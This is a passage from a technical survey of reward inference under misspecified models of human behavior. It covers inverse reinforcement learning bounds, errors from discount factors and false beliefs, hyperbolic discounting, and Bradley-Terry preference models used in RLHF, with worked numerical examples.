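The three gridworlds were 8-by-4 with walls, lava, a goal with a reward of 3, and a waypoint with a reward of 1, where the agent could stop to avoid a longer and more dangerous trip. On 30% of moves, the agent slipped in a direction it had not chosen. The learner knew everything except the goal's reward, and tried 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues computed exactly how often a demonstrator would visit each state, so these results have no sampling error.

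A demonstrator who underestimated slipping headed for the goal too often, and one who discounted too heavily stopped at the waypoint too often. The KL divergence and the squared error in the inferred reward both grew as either bias grew. Hong and colleagues describe the error as growing sub-linearly with the divergence. In one gridworld, a false belief about slipping raised both the reward error and the divergence faster than in the other two. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

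In Lunar Lander, a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width, and the learner tried 32 values. It modeled the demonstrator as a nearly optimal neural-network policy. The demonstrators with false beliefs misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power gives, so they did not move far enough to reach the pad. To simulate demonstrators who were still learning, Hong and colleagues stopped training early. They averaged results over 10 datasets of 10,000 observations each. The trend was the same as in the gridworlds.

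For the last experiment, they recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained one policy, the clone, to imitate all of them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-center. The clone was then used as the true person, and the learner's model was a mixture of the nearly optimal policy and the clone. As the clone's share increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The result was similar when the model was fixed at the nearly optimal policy and the demonstrator varied instead.

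These results show that several plausible biases do not cause sudden jumps in the inferred reward. They are a weaker test of the theorem because Hong and colleagues don't report c for any task, so readers cannot compare the errors with the bound. The limited range of parameters also forces the curves to level off. In the gridworlds, for example, the squared error cannot exceed 4. If the curves are sub-linear, the reward error per unit of divergence is largest when the model is nearly right.

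In the experiment with human data, mixing the clone into the model always reduces the divergence, whatever the players did, so the only finding is that the reward error fell. Real improvements to a model of human behavior might correct some mistakes and leave others, instead of moving straight toward the truth. The clone also models 10 people as if they were one person.

Some independent evidence is consistent with this. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong behavioral models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that reducing the misspecification reduces those errors. Later authors have sometimes cited only the pessimistic half of Hong and colleagues' work. For example, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle, including in continuous control. Hong and colleagues' theorem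 about adversarial biases fits that claim, but their continuous-control experiments showed no such brittleness.

### Skalse and Abate's objections

Skalse and Abate raised three objections to this work in 2024. The work assumes that a single reward fits the data best, although in most real problems many rewards fit equally well. It measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be large for equivalent rewards and small for opposite ones. It also relies on strong log-concavity without establishing when that holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations to some extent. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest equivalence classes of rewards and better distance measures as future work.

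The bound as stated fails when the reward is ambiguous. If the café learner has separate parameters for tea and coffee, adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted choices. The log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is 0. Selecting a single reward from each set of equivalent ones removes the flat direction. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this with a normalization constraint, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does it with a least-squares criterion.

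Normalization doesn't make the parameter distance meaningful, however. Suppose the cyclist's habit makes juice look 0.5 better than it is. The squared error from this same mistake is 0.17 if the three values must average 0, 0.25 if tea must be 0, and 0.5 if juice must be 0.

Hong and colleagues defend parameter distance by pointing out that someone may use the reward in an unknown environment. They could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment, because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between rewards. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment and the discount factor.

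A bound on parameters can also give a bound on STARC distance if the person's preferences have a known minimum strength. (This argument is not from the works cited.) As calculated earlier, the STARC distance stays within 0.1 if the reward shifts by at most 19.9% of its length, once shaping and redistribution are removed. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the shift is at most a fixed multiple of the parameter error, so the KL bound also limits the shift. Without a known minimum strength, the bound on parameters does not give a bound on STARC distance, as the reversed preference in the café example shows.

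The third objection can be answered better now than in 2022. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that under the entropy model, the log-likelihood for unlimited data is concave if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the task has a fixed number of steps. The reason is easiest to see when each action has only one possible result. The log-probability of an action is proportional to the value of taking it minus the value of the current state. When these terms are added along a route, the values of the intermediate states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving the route's total reward minus the value of the starting state. The total reward is linear in the parameters and the value of the starting state is convex in them, so the difference is concave.

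This also explains how the three-by-three grid can violate Hong and colleagues' assumption without ruling out the bound. Suppose that going up leads to a choice between two goals, worth θ and 10 − θ. Under the entropy model, the probability of going up still falls and then rises as θ increases. But a learner that sees the whole route also sees which goal the person reaches, and the route's log-likelihood is concave. Under Boltzmann rationality, the cancellation fails, and in this example the average log-likelihood still has an upward kink at θ = 5.

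Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the curvature is zero only in directions that leave the person's behavior unchanged, and that these directions are the same for every θ. Within a bounded set of parameters, strong concavity therefore holds exactly when the behavior determines the parameters. If the behavior does not determine them, the learner can discard the flat directions and apply the analysis to the rest. For the entropy model with linear rewards, this resolves the objections about uniqueness and concavity, although c may still be tiny.

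The answer does not extend to parameters that aren't weights on known features, such as the position of a landing pad. With limited data and random outcomes, even the entropy model's log-likelihood may not be concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with one observed trajectory, where the average loss is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another, and 1.64 for the reward halfway between them. A related loss that uses the expected value of the next state, rather than the value of the state that actually came next, stays convex.

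Skalse and Abate's framework requires that some candidate reward reproduce the person's behavior exactly. When the rewards are built from a few features and the behavior comes from a real person, usually none does. Maximum likelihood still gives an answer in that case, and the KL bound still applies to it.

### What more data can and cannot correct

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study learning from a limited number of demonstrations, without assuming that the expert follows the entropy model for any reward. They compare the learner's estimate from n demonstrated trajectories with the parameters that would fit best with unlimited data. Once n is large enough, the curvature-weighted squared distance between the two shrinks roughly as d⋆/n. Earlier guarantees for related measures of error shrank only as 1/√n. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better when the model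 is right and each action has only one possible result.

d⋆ is an effective number of parameters. With an entropy weight of 1, it equals the actual number of parameters when the model is correct and actions have deterministic outcomes. More generally, it measures how much the expert's behavior varies relative to the curvature of the loss, so misspecification can also change how much data the learner needs.

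These rates describe convergence to the best-fitting reward, which may differ from the true reward. The short proof above bounds the distance between the two. In the café, the typical sampling error in the inferred difference between tea and coffee is about 2/√n after n mornings. After 100 mornings it is about 0.2, the same size as the error from the cyclist's habit, and after 10,000 it is about 0.02.

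As the amount of data grows, the learned policy's KL divergence from the expert's behavior approaches K(θ̂), the smallest value that any candidate reward can achieve. A learner can estimate K(θ̂) by comparing its predictions with the data. But the error in the reward depends on how much larger K(θ⋆) is, which the learner can't measure without knowing θ⋆.

Under the entropy model, K(θ⋆) is the value, including the entropy bonus, that a person loses by not following the ideal policy for her reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this loss equals the KL divergence between her behavior and that policy, added up over the steps of the task and multiplied by the entropy weight. The cyclist, for instance, loses 0.0050 a morning through her habit, exactly the K(θ⋆) calculated earlier. So when c is not too small, people who lose little value through their habits cannot mislead the learner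 much about their parameters.

Villin and colleagues use the same kind of loss in their November 2026 guarantee for mistaken experts, which they extend to environments where the expert gave no demonstrations. The extension adds a term to the bound for aspects of the reward that none of the demonstrations could reveal. Only a more varied set of environments can reduce this term.

Neither 2026 paper tests its guarantee on an expert who deviates from the assumed model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work is entirely theoretical, and the experts in Villin and colleagues' experiments follow the model exactly.

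## A person who discounts the future or sees the world differently

A learner can have the right formula for how a person chooses but the wrong value for one of its parameters. A wrong inverse temperature leaves the inferred ranking of policies intact, as shown earlier, but a wrong discount factor does not. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out every guarantee with ε below 0.5. They proved the same for errors about the effects of actions.

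### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate note that the many estimates of how steeply people discount future rewards cover a fairly wide range. The theorem applies to any behavioral model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which includes optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. If the person's discount factor differs at all from the one the learner assumes, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions in the environment make no difference to what happens next.

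The reason is that shaping preserves rankings only for the discount factor used to build it. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99, and consider shaping the cyclist's reward with Φ = 10,000 at the park gate and 0 everywhere else. (The calculations with the cyclist and her choices in this part do not come from the works cited, except where a work is named.)

| | Original reward | Shaped with γ = 0.99 |
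|---|---|---|
| Home to park gate | 0 | 9,900 |
| Either park path | 2 | −9,998 |
| Return through the park at γ = 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Return through the park at γ = 0.98 | 1.96 | 101.96 |
| Return by the cycle lane at γ = 0.98 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

A model that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 predicts the same behavior for both rewards, so no amount of data can distinguish them. At 0.98, the gain and the loss no longer cancel and leave (0.99 − 0.98) × 10,000 = 100, which is far more than anything else in her reward. With Φ = −10,000, the park would lose 100 instead. If the factors were 0.99 and 0.9899, a Φ of a million would have the same effect.

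A learner could avoid this problem by choosing the smallest reward that fits. But a person's true reward can also combine a large loss now with a large gain later. Suppose the cyclist can pay 9,850 now to receive 10,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the offer is worth 9,900 − 9,850 = 50 to her, so she accepts. A learner that is given both amounts but uses a discount factor of 0.98 values the offer at 9,800 − 9,850 = −50. To explain her choice, it has to add 100 to her reward, perhaps by inferring that she likes paying.

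The proof has two cases because the STARC distance needs a discount factor and the theorem holds for any choice. If the distance's factor differs from the learner's, some reward has effects that cancel under the learner's factor but not under the distance's. The learner's model predicts the same behavior for this reward and its negative, which are at distance 1, so condition 2 of the definition fails. If the distance's factor differs from the person's, the person behaves identically under two opposite rewards, so any single answer the learner gives is at least 0.5 from one of them.

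For the Boltzmann and entropy models, the second case is even worse than the theorem states. A person's true reward can include huge terms that cancel under her own discount factor. These terms don't affect her behavior or the inferred reward, but they dominate her true reward when it is evaluated with the learner's discount factor. Since both models can fit almost any behavior, for some people the inferred reward is almost exactly the reverse of the true one, so no guarantee with ε below 1 is possible.

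### Keeping a reward with its discount factor

The theorem compares the two rewards using a single discount factor. If each reward keeps its own discount factor, the damage is much smaller. This argument also does not come from the works cited.

Define the *shortfall* of an action as the return a person loses by taking it once and acting as well as possible afterwards. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probabilities of the actions in a state determine their shortfalls. A learner with the wrong discount factor therefore still infers the right shortfalls. The expected return of any policy π is

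(best possible return) − E[shortfall at step 0 + γ × shortfall at step 1 + γ² × shortfall at step 2 + …].

The learner therefore ranks policies using the right shortfalls but slightly wrong weights, such as 0.99ᵗ instead of 0.98ᵗ. The optimal policies are the same. The rest of the ranking is close to correct for short tasks, but after about 68 steps the learner's weight is twice the correct one. A machine that optimizes the inferred reward in the same environment, with the same wrong discount factor, will do what the person considers best.

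The learner's adjusted reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the cyclist gets a new offer, to pay 9,650 now and receive 10,000 after three steps. The offer is worth 53 to her, but the learner, even with its extra 100 for paying, values it at −138 and would refuse it on her behalf. The learner would need to add 291 instead of 100 to match her valuation. So no single adjusted reward explains both choices, and the guarantee by Villin and colleagues for mistaken experts doesn't apply, because it requires the expert to act on the same adjusted reward in every environment.

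A good fit in one environment is again no evidence that the model is right. But the learner may also be able to detect a wrong discount factor by fitting a single reward to choices about offers with different delays, since the wrong factor may not fit them all.

### False beliefs about the environment

Skalse and Abate prove a matching theorem for the transition function. It covers every behavioral model that is unaffected by next-state redistribution, which again includes the three standard ones. If the transition function in the learner's model differs from the one the person acts on, even for one action in one state, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

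A bet on a coin shows why. A reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails averages 0 if the coin is fair, and so does the reverse. A model that assumes a fair coin can't distinguish either reward from indifference to the result. But if heads comes up 51% of the time, the first reward averages 510 − 490 = 20 and the second averages −20. With a smaller bias, larger payoffs would produce the same averages.

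Skalse and Abate give a more natural example, a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, someone who tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work similarly. Suppose, for illustration, that one reward gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each of the two diagonals. Trying to go right then earns an average of 1 under either reward. If leftward moves get the same values with the signs reversed, the two rewards lead to identical behavior on slippery ground. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second.

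There is good evidence that people are systematically wrong about the effects of their actions. Hong and colleagues cite studies showing that people underestimate the effects of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over random events. They model the second bias, called the illusion of control, by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling. With two outcomes and n = 2, a person who succeeds 70% of the time believes they succeed 84% of the time.

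False beliefs do more harm than an unusual discount factor, because acting on them can make a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose the coin is fair, the cyclist believes that heads comes up 51% of the time, and a bet on heads costs 10. She expects to gain 10 per bet, but on average she loses 10. A learner that assumes she knows the odds can explain her betting only by inferring that she gets enjoyment worth 20 from each bet. A machine that bet for her on this basis would also lose 10 per bet on average, but it would record each bet as a gain of 10.

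### Why bounds on the same errors can exist

Hong and colleagues derived two bounds in 2022 that appear to contradict these theorems. They take a person and a learner who both use the entropy model, and bound the KL divergence K(θ⋆) from the previous section. If the person's discount factor is γ⋆ and the learner assumes γ̃, then

K(θ⋆) ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆)),

where |A| is the number of actions and no reward is larger than R_max in either direction. For false beliefs about the environment, the bound is

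K(θ⋆) ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

Here Δ is the largest value, across all states and actions, of the summed absolute differences between the true and believed probabilities of each possible next state. Both bounds imply that a small enough bias causes only a small error in the reward parameters, because K(θ⋆) limits that error.

The bounds and the theorems are consistent because R_max limits how large the canceling terms can be. If no entry in the cyclist's reward may exceed 5 in size, shaping can change the reward for a park path by at most 10. So Φ at the park gate is at most 10, and a discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 uncanceled, which is less than the 0.49 by which the cycle lane beats the park. In a long task, Φ can build up to 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 under the same cap, which leaves 10 uncanceled at a single step. This is why the bounds grow so fast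 as γ approaches 1.

But a cap alone would not restore a guarantee on STARC distance, because STARC ignores scale. Dividing the terms in the example above by 10,000 gives 0.99 and −1, which any reasonable cap allows, and leaves a remainder of 0.01. If the cyclist is otherwise nearly indifferent, that remainder determines the ranking. The bounds by Hong and colleagues measure absolute error, which is small here, but a STARC guarantee would again require a minimum strength of preference.

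The bounds are also too loose to be useful as numbers. The gridworlds used by Hong and colleagues have 5 actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If one side uses 0.97 instead, the first bound gives

2 × 5 × 3 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.03) = 500.

With rewards in this range, the KL divergence between two such policies cannot exceed about 302, so a bound of 500 excludes nothing. For the bound to fall to 0.1, the two discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.0000013. Someone who believes she slips on 20% of moves but really slips on 30% has Δ = 0.2, which makes the second bound 15,000. The proofs replace a weighted average over actions with a sum. Keeping the average removes the factor |A| and lowers the 500 to 100, which still barely constrains behavior.

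A simplified version of those gridworlds gives a better idea of how large the error is likely to be. Suppose a person can stop at a waypoint that gives a reward of 1 per step from now on, or walk 45 steps to a goal that gives 3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.97, a Boltzmann-rational person nearly always stops at the waypoint. A learner that assumes 0.98 infers that the goal gives only 2.09 per step. This error is substantial but bounded, because only one number in the reward is unknown.

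### When the expert acts in a different environment

Sometimes the person has correct beliefs about their own environment, but the learner's environment is different, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a different model of car. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that assumes maximal causal entropy and observes only how often the expert visits each state. The reward depends only on the state, since the best action for reaching a goal may differ between the two environments. The learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state equally often in its own environment as the expert does in theirs. Such a policy does not always exist, and the paper gives an exact condition for when it does.

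Viano and colleagues compare two learned policies, one from demonstrations in the expert's environment and one from demonstrations in the learner's own. The difference in true return between them is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where d measures the difference between the environments in the same way as Δ above. This limits the reward lost by following the learned policy. It does not limit how far the inferred reward is from the true one. At γ = 0.99, the bound is smaller than the largest conceivable loss only if the two environments differ on about 1% of outcomes or less.

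Viano and colleagues also give an example with one choice between a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad state, worth −1. The expert always aims for the good state but ends up in the bad one 10% of the time. In the learner's environment, aiming for the good state always works, so the learner deliberately goes to the bad state 10% of the time to match how often the expert visits each state. With γ = 0.9, its return is 7.2 instead of the possible 9, a loss of 1.8. The bound, which they describe as tight, is 18 here. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but it doesn't show that the bound needs the factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

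The reward inferred in this example is better than the policy. It is 0.24 per step higher in the good state than in the bad one, when the true difference is 2. The good state still ranks higher, so a machine that always took the best action under this reward would lose nothing. But if the expert had slipped more than half the time, the learner would have inferred that she preferred the bad state.

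To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues treat learning as a game between a player and an opponent. At each step the player acts with probability α, and otherwise the opponent makes the worst move available. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the two together produce the expert's visits, then keeps only the player's policy. In the example, with α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the player always goes to the good one and the loss disappears. The general guarantee is weaker. With the opponent's strength 1 − α set to d/2, as in the example, the bound on the loss is about twice the bound for the ordinary method.

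Experiments used four gridworlds and a fifth grid with a more complicated reward. Up to 20% of moves led to a random cell in the expert's environment, and up to 10% in the learner's. As expected, the ordinary method did worse as the difference between the environments grew, while the robust method stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the ordinary one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparisons use the best of four values of α, but the user of a real system would have to choose α in advance. If the opponent is too weak, the loss again grows in proportion to the mismatch, and if it is too strong, the policy becomes overcautious, so a reasonable choice requires a rough estimate of how much the two environments differ.

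### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

So far, we have assumed that the person discounts exponentially, by the same factor for every step of delay. Behavioral research suggests that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... The first step of delay halves a reward's value, but the tenth reduces it by only about 9%.

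This can reverse a person's ranking of two future rewards. Suppose the cyclist, with k = 1, can have a reward of 10 or wait one more step for 15.

| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | Wait for the 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

The rewards stay the same throughout, unlike in the later case of a person whose preferences change over months or years. Under exponential discounting, the reward of 15 is always worth 1.5γ times as much as the reward of 10, so the preference never reverses. Only exponential discounting has this property.

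Preference reversals make it unclear what acting optimally means. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

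The paper defines three kinds of people who handle this differently. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so she joins and exercises. A *naïve* person follows whatever plan looks best now, without expecting to change her mind, so she joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would not exercise, so she never joins. With exponential discounting, all three behave optimally.

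Skalse and Abate turn each definition into a noisy model by replacing Q⋆ in the Boltzmann formula with the action values that such a person would use. With β = 1, the probabilities for the gym come out as follows. (The percentages are not in the paper. Its formula for the resolute person omits the discount on the immediate reward, which is included here.)

| Person | Joins | Exercises once a member |
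|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Naïve | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

Now suppose a learner watches the naïve person but assumes exponential discounting and Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The person usually joins the gym and usually doesn't exercise. The simplest explanation under the learner's model is that she likes joining gyms, with a reward of 1 instead of −1, and that exercise is not worth the effort. This explanation fits her behavior perfectly for any discount factor. A machine that optimized the inferred reward would buy her a membership but not have her exercise. Judged from the start, that outcome is worth −1, the worst of the three.

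### When even the right model is not enough

Skalse and Abate show that even if the learner has the correct hyperbolic model, the person's behavior may not reveal which policy is best for her under exponential discounting. Let d(1) be the weight she gives to a reward one step away, and let γ be the exponential discount factor. If d(1) differs from γ, then in nearly every environment with a limit on the number of steps, for every reward there is another that produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies when discounted exponentially with γ. If d(1) equals γ but the two kinds of discounting differ later, some environments still have this problem.

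The mechanism is the same as for a wrong discount factor. With k = 1, the cyclist gives the second leg half the weight, so adding 10 to her reward for riding to the bridge and subtracting 20 from both lanes doesn't change her behavior. Even a learner that knows exactly how she discounts therefore can't tell which reward is hers. At γ = 0.9, the same change in reward changes the value of the bridge by 10 − 18 = −8, which makes the park the best route.

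The theorem covers all three kinds of people, but the published proof for the resolute person works only when the relevant choice comes at the first step. For her, the ratio between the weights of successive steps rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4, so a change that cancels at one step doesn't cancel at the next. The results also apply only to tasks with a maximum length, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless task.

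This ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to discount differently from the person. With the right model, the learner can still work out how the same person would value each action in the same environment. But we may want more than that, since few people would ask a machine to reproduce their failure to exercise. The right policy might be the one she would choose well in advance. Skalse and Abate prove that if one policy has a higher undiscounted total reward than another, a hyperbolic discounter also prefers it when she chooses far enough before the start. In the gym example, the undiscounted total for joining and exercising is 30 − 16 − 1 = 13. The learner can't infer that ranking from her behavior either, because the change to the bridge and its lanes lowers the undiscounted total by 10.

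Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of discounting. Their earlier results imply part of the answer, although neither paper includes this step. Reward changes that cancel out for a naïve or sophisticated person can be used to construct a reward and its negative. The person behaves the same way under both, but the two rank policies in opposite orders under exponential discounting at any γ other than d(1). Whatever the learner assumes, the reward it infers is at least 0.5 away from one of the two, so no behavioral model can be ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

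More behavior in the same environment can't remove this ambiguity, but behavior in other environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments will transfer to new ones if their transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the data do not fully identify the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead trains a model to predict rewards directly from behavior. It doesn't assume that the behavior is close to optimal, but it needs examples from people whose rewards are already known. According to Hong and colleagues, the 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan also showed that a learner that knows how a person is irrational can infer the reward better from that person's behavior than from an optimal expert's.

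## A person whose comparisons follow a different rule

Developers of language systems rarely infer rewards from demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. They then train the system to produce responses that score highly. The fit requires a rule for how raters choose, and most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*:

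probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The log-odds of the preference then equal the reward gap r_A − r_B. With two options, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so a wrong inverse temperature again changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

Raters compare outcomes, such as drinks, responses or complete trips. A policy can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities, so a learner that ranks outcomes correctly may still rank policies wrongly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the win were worth 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. The three outcomes rank the same way in both cases,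 so raters who never made mistakes would give the same answers.

The learner can tell the cases apart only because raters are inconsistent, and even then the evidence is weak. A Bradley-Terry rater prefers the win to the safe outcome 99.988% of the time if the win is worth 9, and 99.998% of the time if it is worth 11. (Except where a work is named, the calculations in this part do not come from the works cited.)

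### Strong preferences magnify small errors

The slope of log(p/(1 − p)) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so if a rater's quirk shifts a preference probability p by a small amount δ, the inferred gap moves by about δ/(p(1 − p)). The table shows the effect of a shift of half a percentage point.

| Probability before the shift | Estimate from the formula | Exact change, shift up | Exact change, shift down |
|---|---|---|---|
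| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

At 99%, the learner still knows which of the two options is better. The danger is in what it concludes about other pairs, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) showed in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A against B are the log-odds for A against C plus those for C against B. Suppose raters prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The model then predicts that they prefer A to B 67% of the time. If training leaves one model with 99.99% for the first pair and another with 98.01%, their predictions for A against B are 99.5% and 50%. (The paper gives the first figure as 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

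Xu and Kankanhalli also proved that this sensitivity has no upper limit in any smooth model where preferences depend only on the difference between two scores. But extreme sensitivity is uncommon. According to their formula for Bradley-Terry, across all values of the two known probabilities from 0 to 1, the prediction changes more than twice as much as the first probability in 7% of cases, and more than ten times as much in 0.3%.

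This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the cyclist prefers tea to juice 99% of the time and coffee to juice 98.8% of the time. The gaps are 4.60 and 4.41, so tea ranks slightly above coffee. If a quirk lowers the 99% to 98.5%, the gap for tea falls to 4.18 and coffee moves ahead. Comparing tea and coffee directly would have been much safer, because she would choose tea 54.6% of the time, and a shift of half a percentage point would change the gap between them by only 0.02.

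Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models show the same sensitivity. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on datasets they wrote of preferences among dogs, cats and birds, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and no example compared the first with the third. Modest changes in that rate moved the trained model's probability of preferring the first animal to the third from near 0 to near 1. Some of the jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimization. They suggest that developers of general-purpose systems may want to weaken very strong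 preferences in the data, although the data would then represent those preferences less accurately.

### Noise with the wrong shape

Bradley-Terry choices arise when a rater perceives the true gap in value between two options plus noise from a logistic distribution. Suppose the noise is normal instead, with a standard deviation of 1, and that juice, coffee and tea are worth 0, 1 and 3. The rater then prefers coffee to juice 84.1% of the time, tea to coffee 97.7%, and tea to juice 99.87%. The log-odds are 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. No set of Bradley-Terry values fits all three, because the third would have to equal the sum of the first two, which is only 5.43.

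The learner has to compromise. One way is to choose the values whose gaps best fit the log-odds by least squares, as Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. If all pairs count equally, this gives gaps of 2.06 and 4.15. The true gaps are 1 and 2, so the ratio is almost exactly right, and the STARC distance is 0.001.

Other fits do worse. The last column of the table gives the probability of tea at which a gamble between tea and juice is as good as a guaranteed coffee.

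| Source of the values | Coffee minus juice | Tea minus coffee | Break-even chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| Least squares, all pairs | 2.06 | 4.15 | 33.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, all pairs equally often | 1.69 | 3.88 | 30.3% |
| Only the two pairs that include juice | 1.67 | 4.94 | 25.3% |

Every row ranks the three drinks correctly. But a machine that used the last row would choose a gamble with a 28% chance of tea, worth 0.84 to the rater, over a guaranteed coffee, worth 1. So this mismatch preserves the ranking of outcomes but can change the ranking of policies.

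Even the ranking of outcomes depends on which pairs the raters compare. If they compare all pairs equally often, and their choices depend only on the gap in value, a better outcome does better against every rival, so both least squares and maximum likelihood rank it higher. If they compare only some pairs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose hot chocolate is worth 3.1, tea 3, lemonade 1.55 and juice 0. Raters compare chocolate only with lemonade, and lemonade otherwise only with juice. Each of these comparisons has log-odds of 2.74, so the learner places chocolate 5.48 above juice. If raters compare tea directly with juice, the log-odds are 6.61, so the learner wrongly ranks tea above chocolate.

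Inattention also distorts large gaps. If a rater answers 2% of comparisons at random, no option can win more than 99% of the time, and no pair can appear more than 4.60 apart. A true gap of 1 appears as 0.98, a gap of 5 as 4.08, and a gap of 10 as 4.59. The better option in each pair still wins more often, but a system that weighs a small risk of a terrible outcome against a minor benefit will greatly underestimate the risk.

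A more serious problem arises when some pairs are easier to judge than others. Suppose the cyclist likes coffee slightly more than tea, choosing it 60% of the time over a tea and 62% of the time over the same tea at a slightly higher price. Between the two teas, she picks the cheaper one 99.9% of the time, because the choice is obvious even though little is at stake. Least squares gives the cheaper tea a value of 2.17, coffee 0.30 and the more expensive tea −2.47. The learner ranks the cheaper tea above coffee, which she prefers, because she so consistently chooses that tea over the more expensive one. More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this.

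Frauen and colleagues, who want to rank language models from human votes, warn that Bradley-Terry scores can be biased when the assumed link between scores and probabilities is wrong or when preferences form cycles. Their framework also covers other scores, such as an option's average win rate. Using the average win rate leads to the same mistake in the example above, since the cheaper tea gets 70% and coffee gets 61%. When preferences form a cycle, there may be no true ranking to recover. If tea beats coffee, coffee beats juice and juice beats tea, each 90% of the time, least squares gives all three drinks the same value and predicts 50% for every pair.

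Near-duplicates can cause errors even if raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) studies scoring functions that, like neural networks, give some pairs almost equal scores. Suppose the scores of two similar responses can't differ by more than 0.01. If raters always prefer the first response, the lowest possible value of the usual training loss is 0.688, and a model that ranks the pair backwards can get 0.698. A loss close to the minimum therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong show that requiring a minimum difference between scores restores a guarantee, and they propose a smaller minimum for responses with similar meanings.

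### Raters who judge decisions

Raters often compare *segments*, which are short stretches of behavior. The usual model assumes they add up the reward within each segment. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each segment departs from the best available behavior. Suppose every step on a grid has a reward of −1 until a walker reaches a goal. One segment goes two steps toward the goal and another goes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters choose at random. But the second segment leaves the walker 4 steps farther from the goal than the best route would have. If raters judge by that difference, they prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

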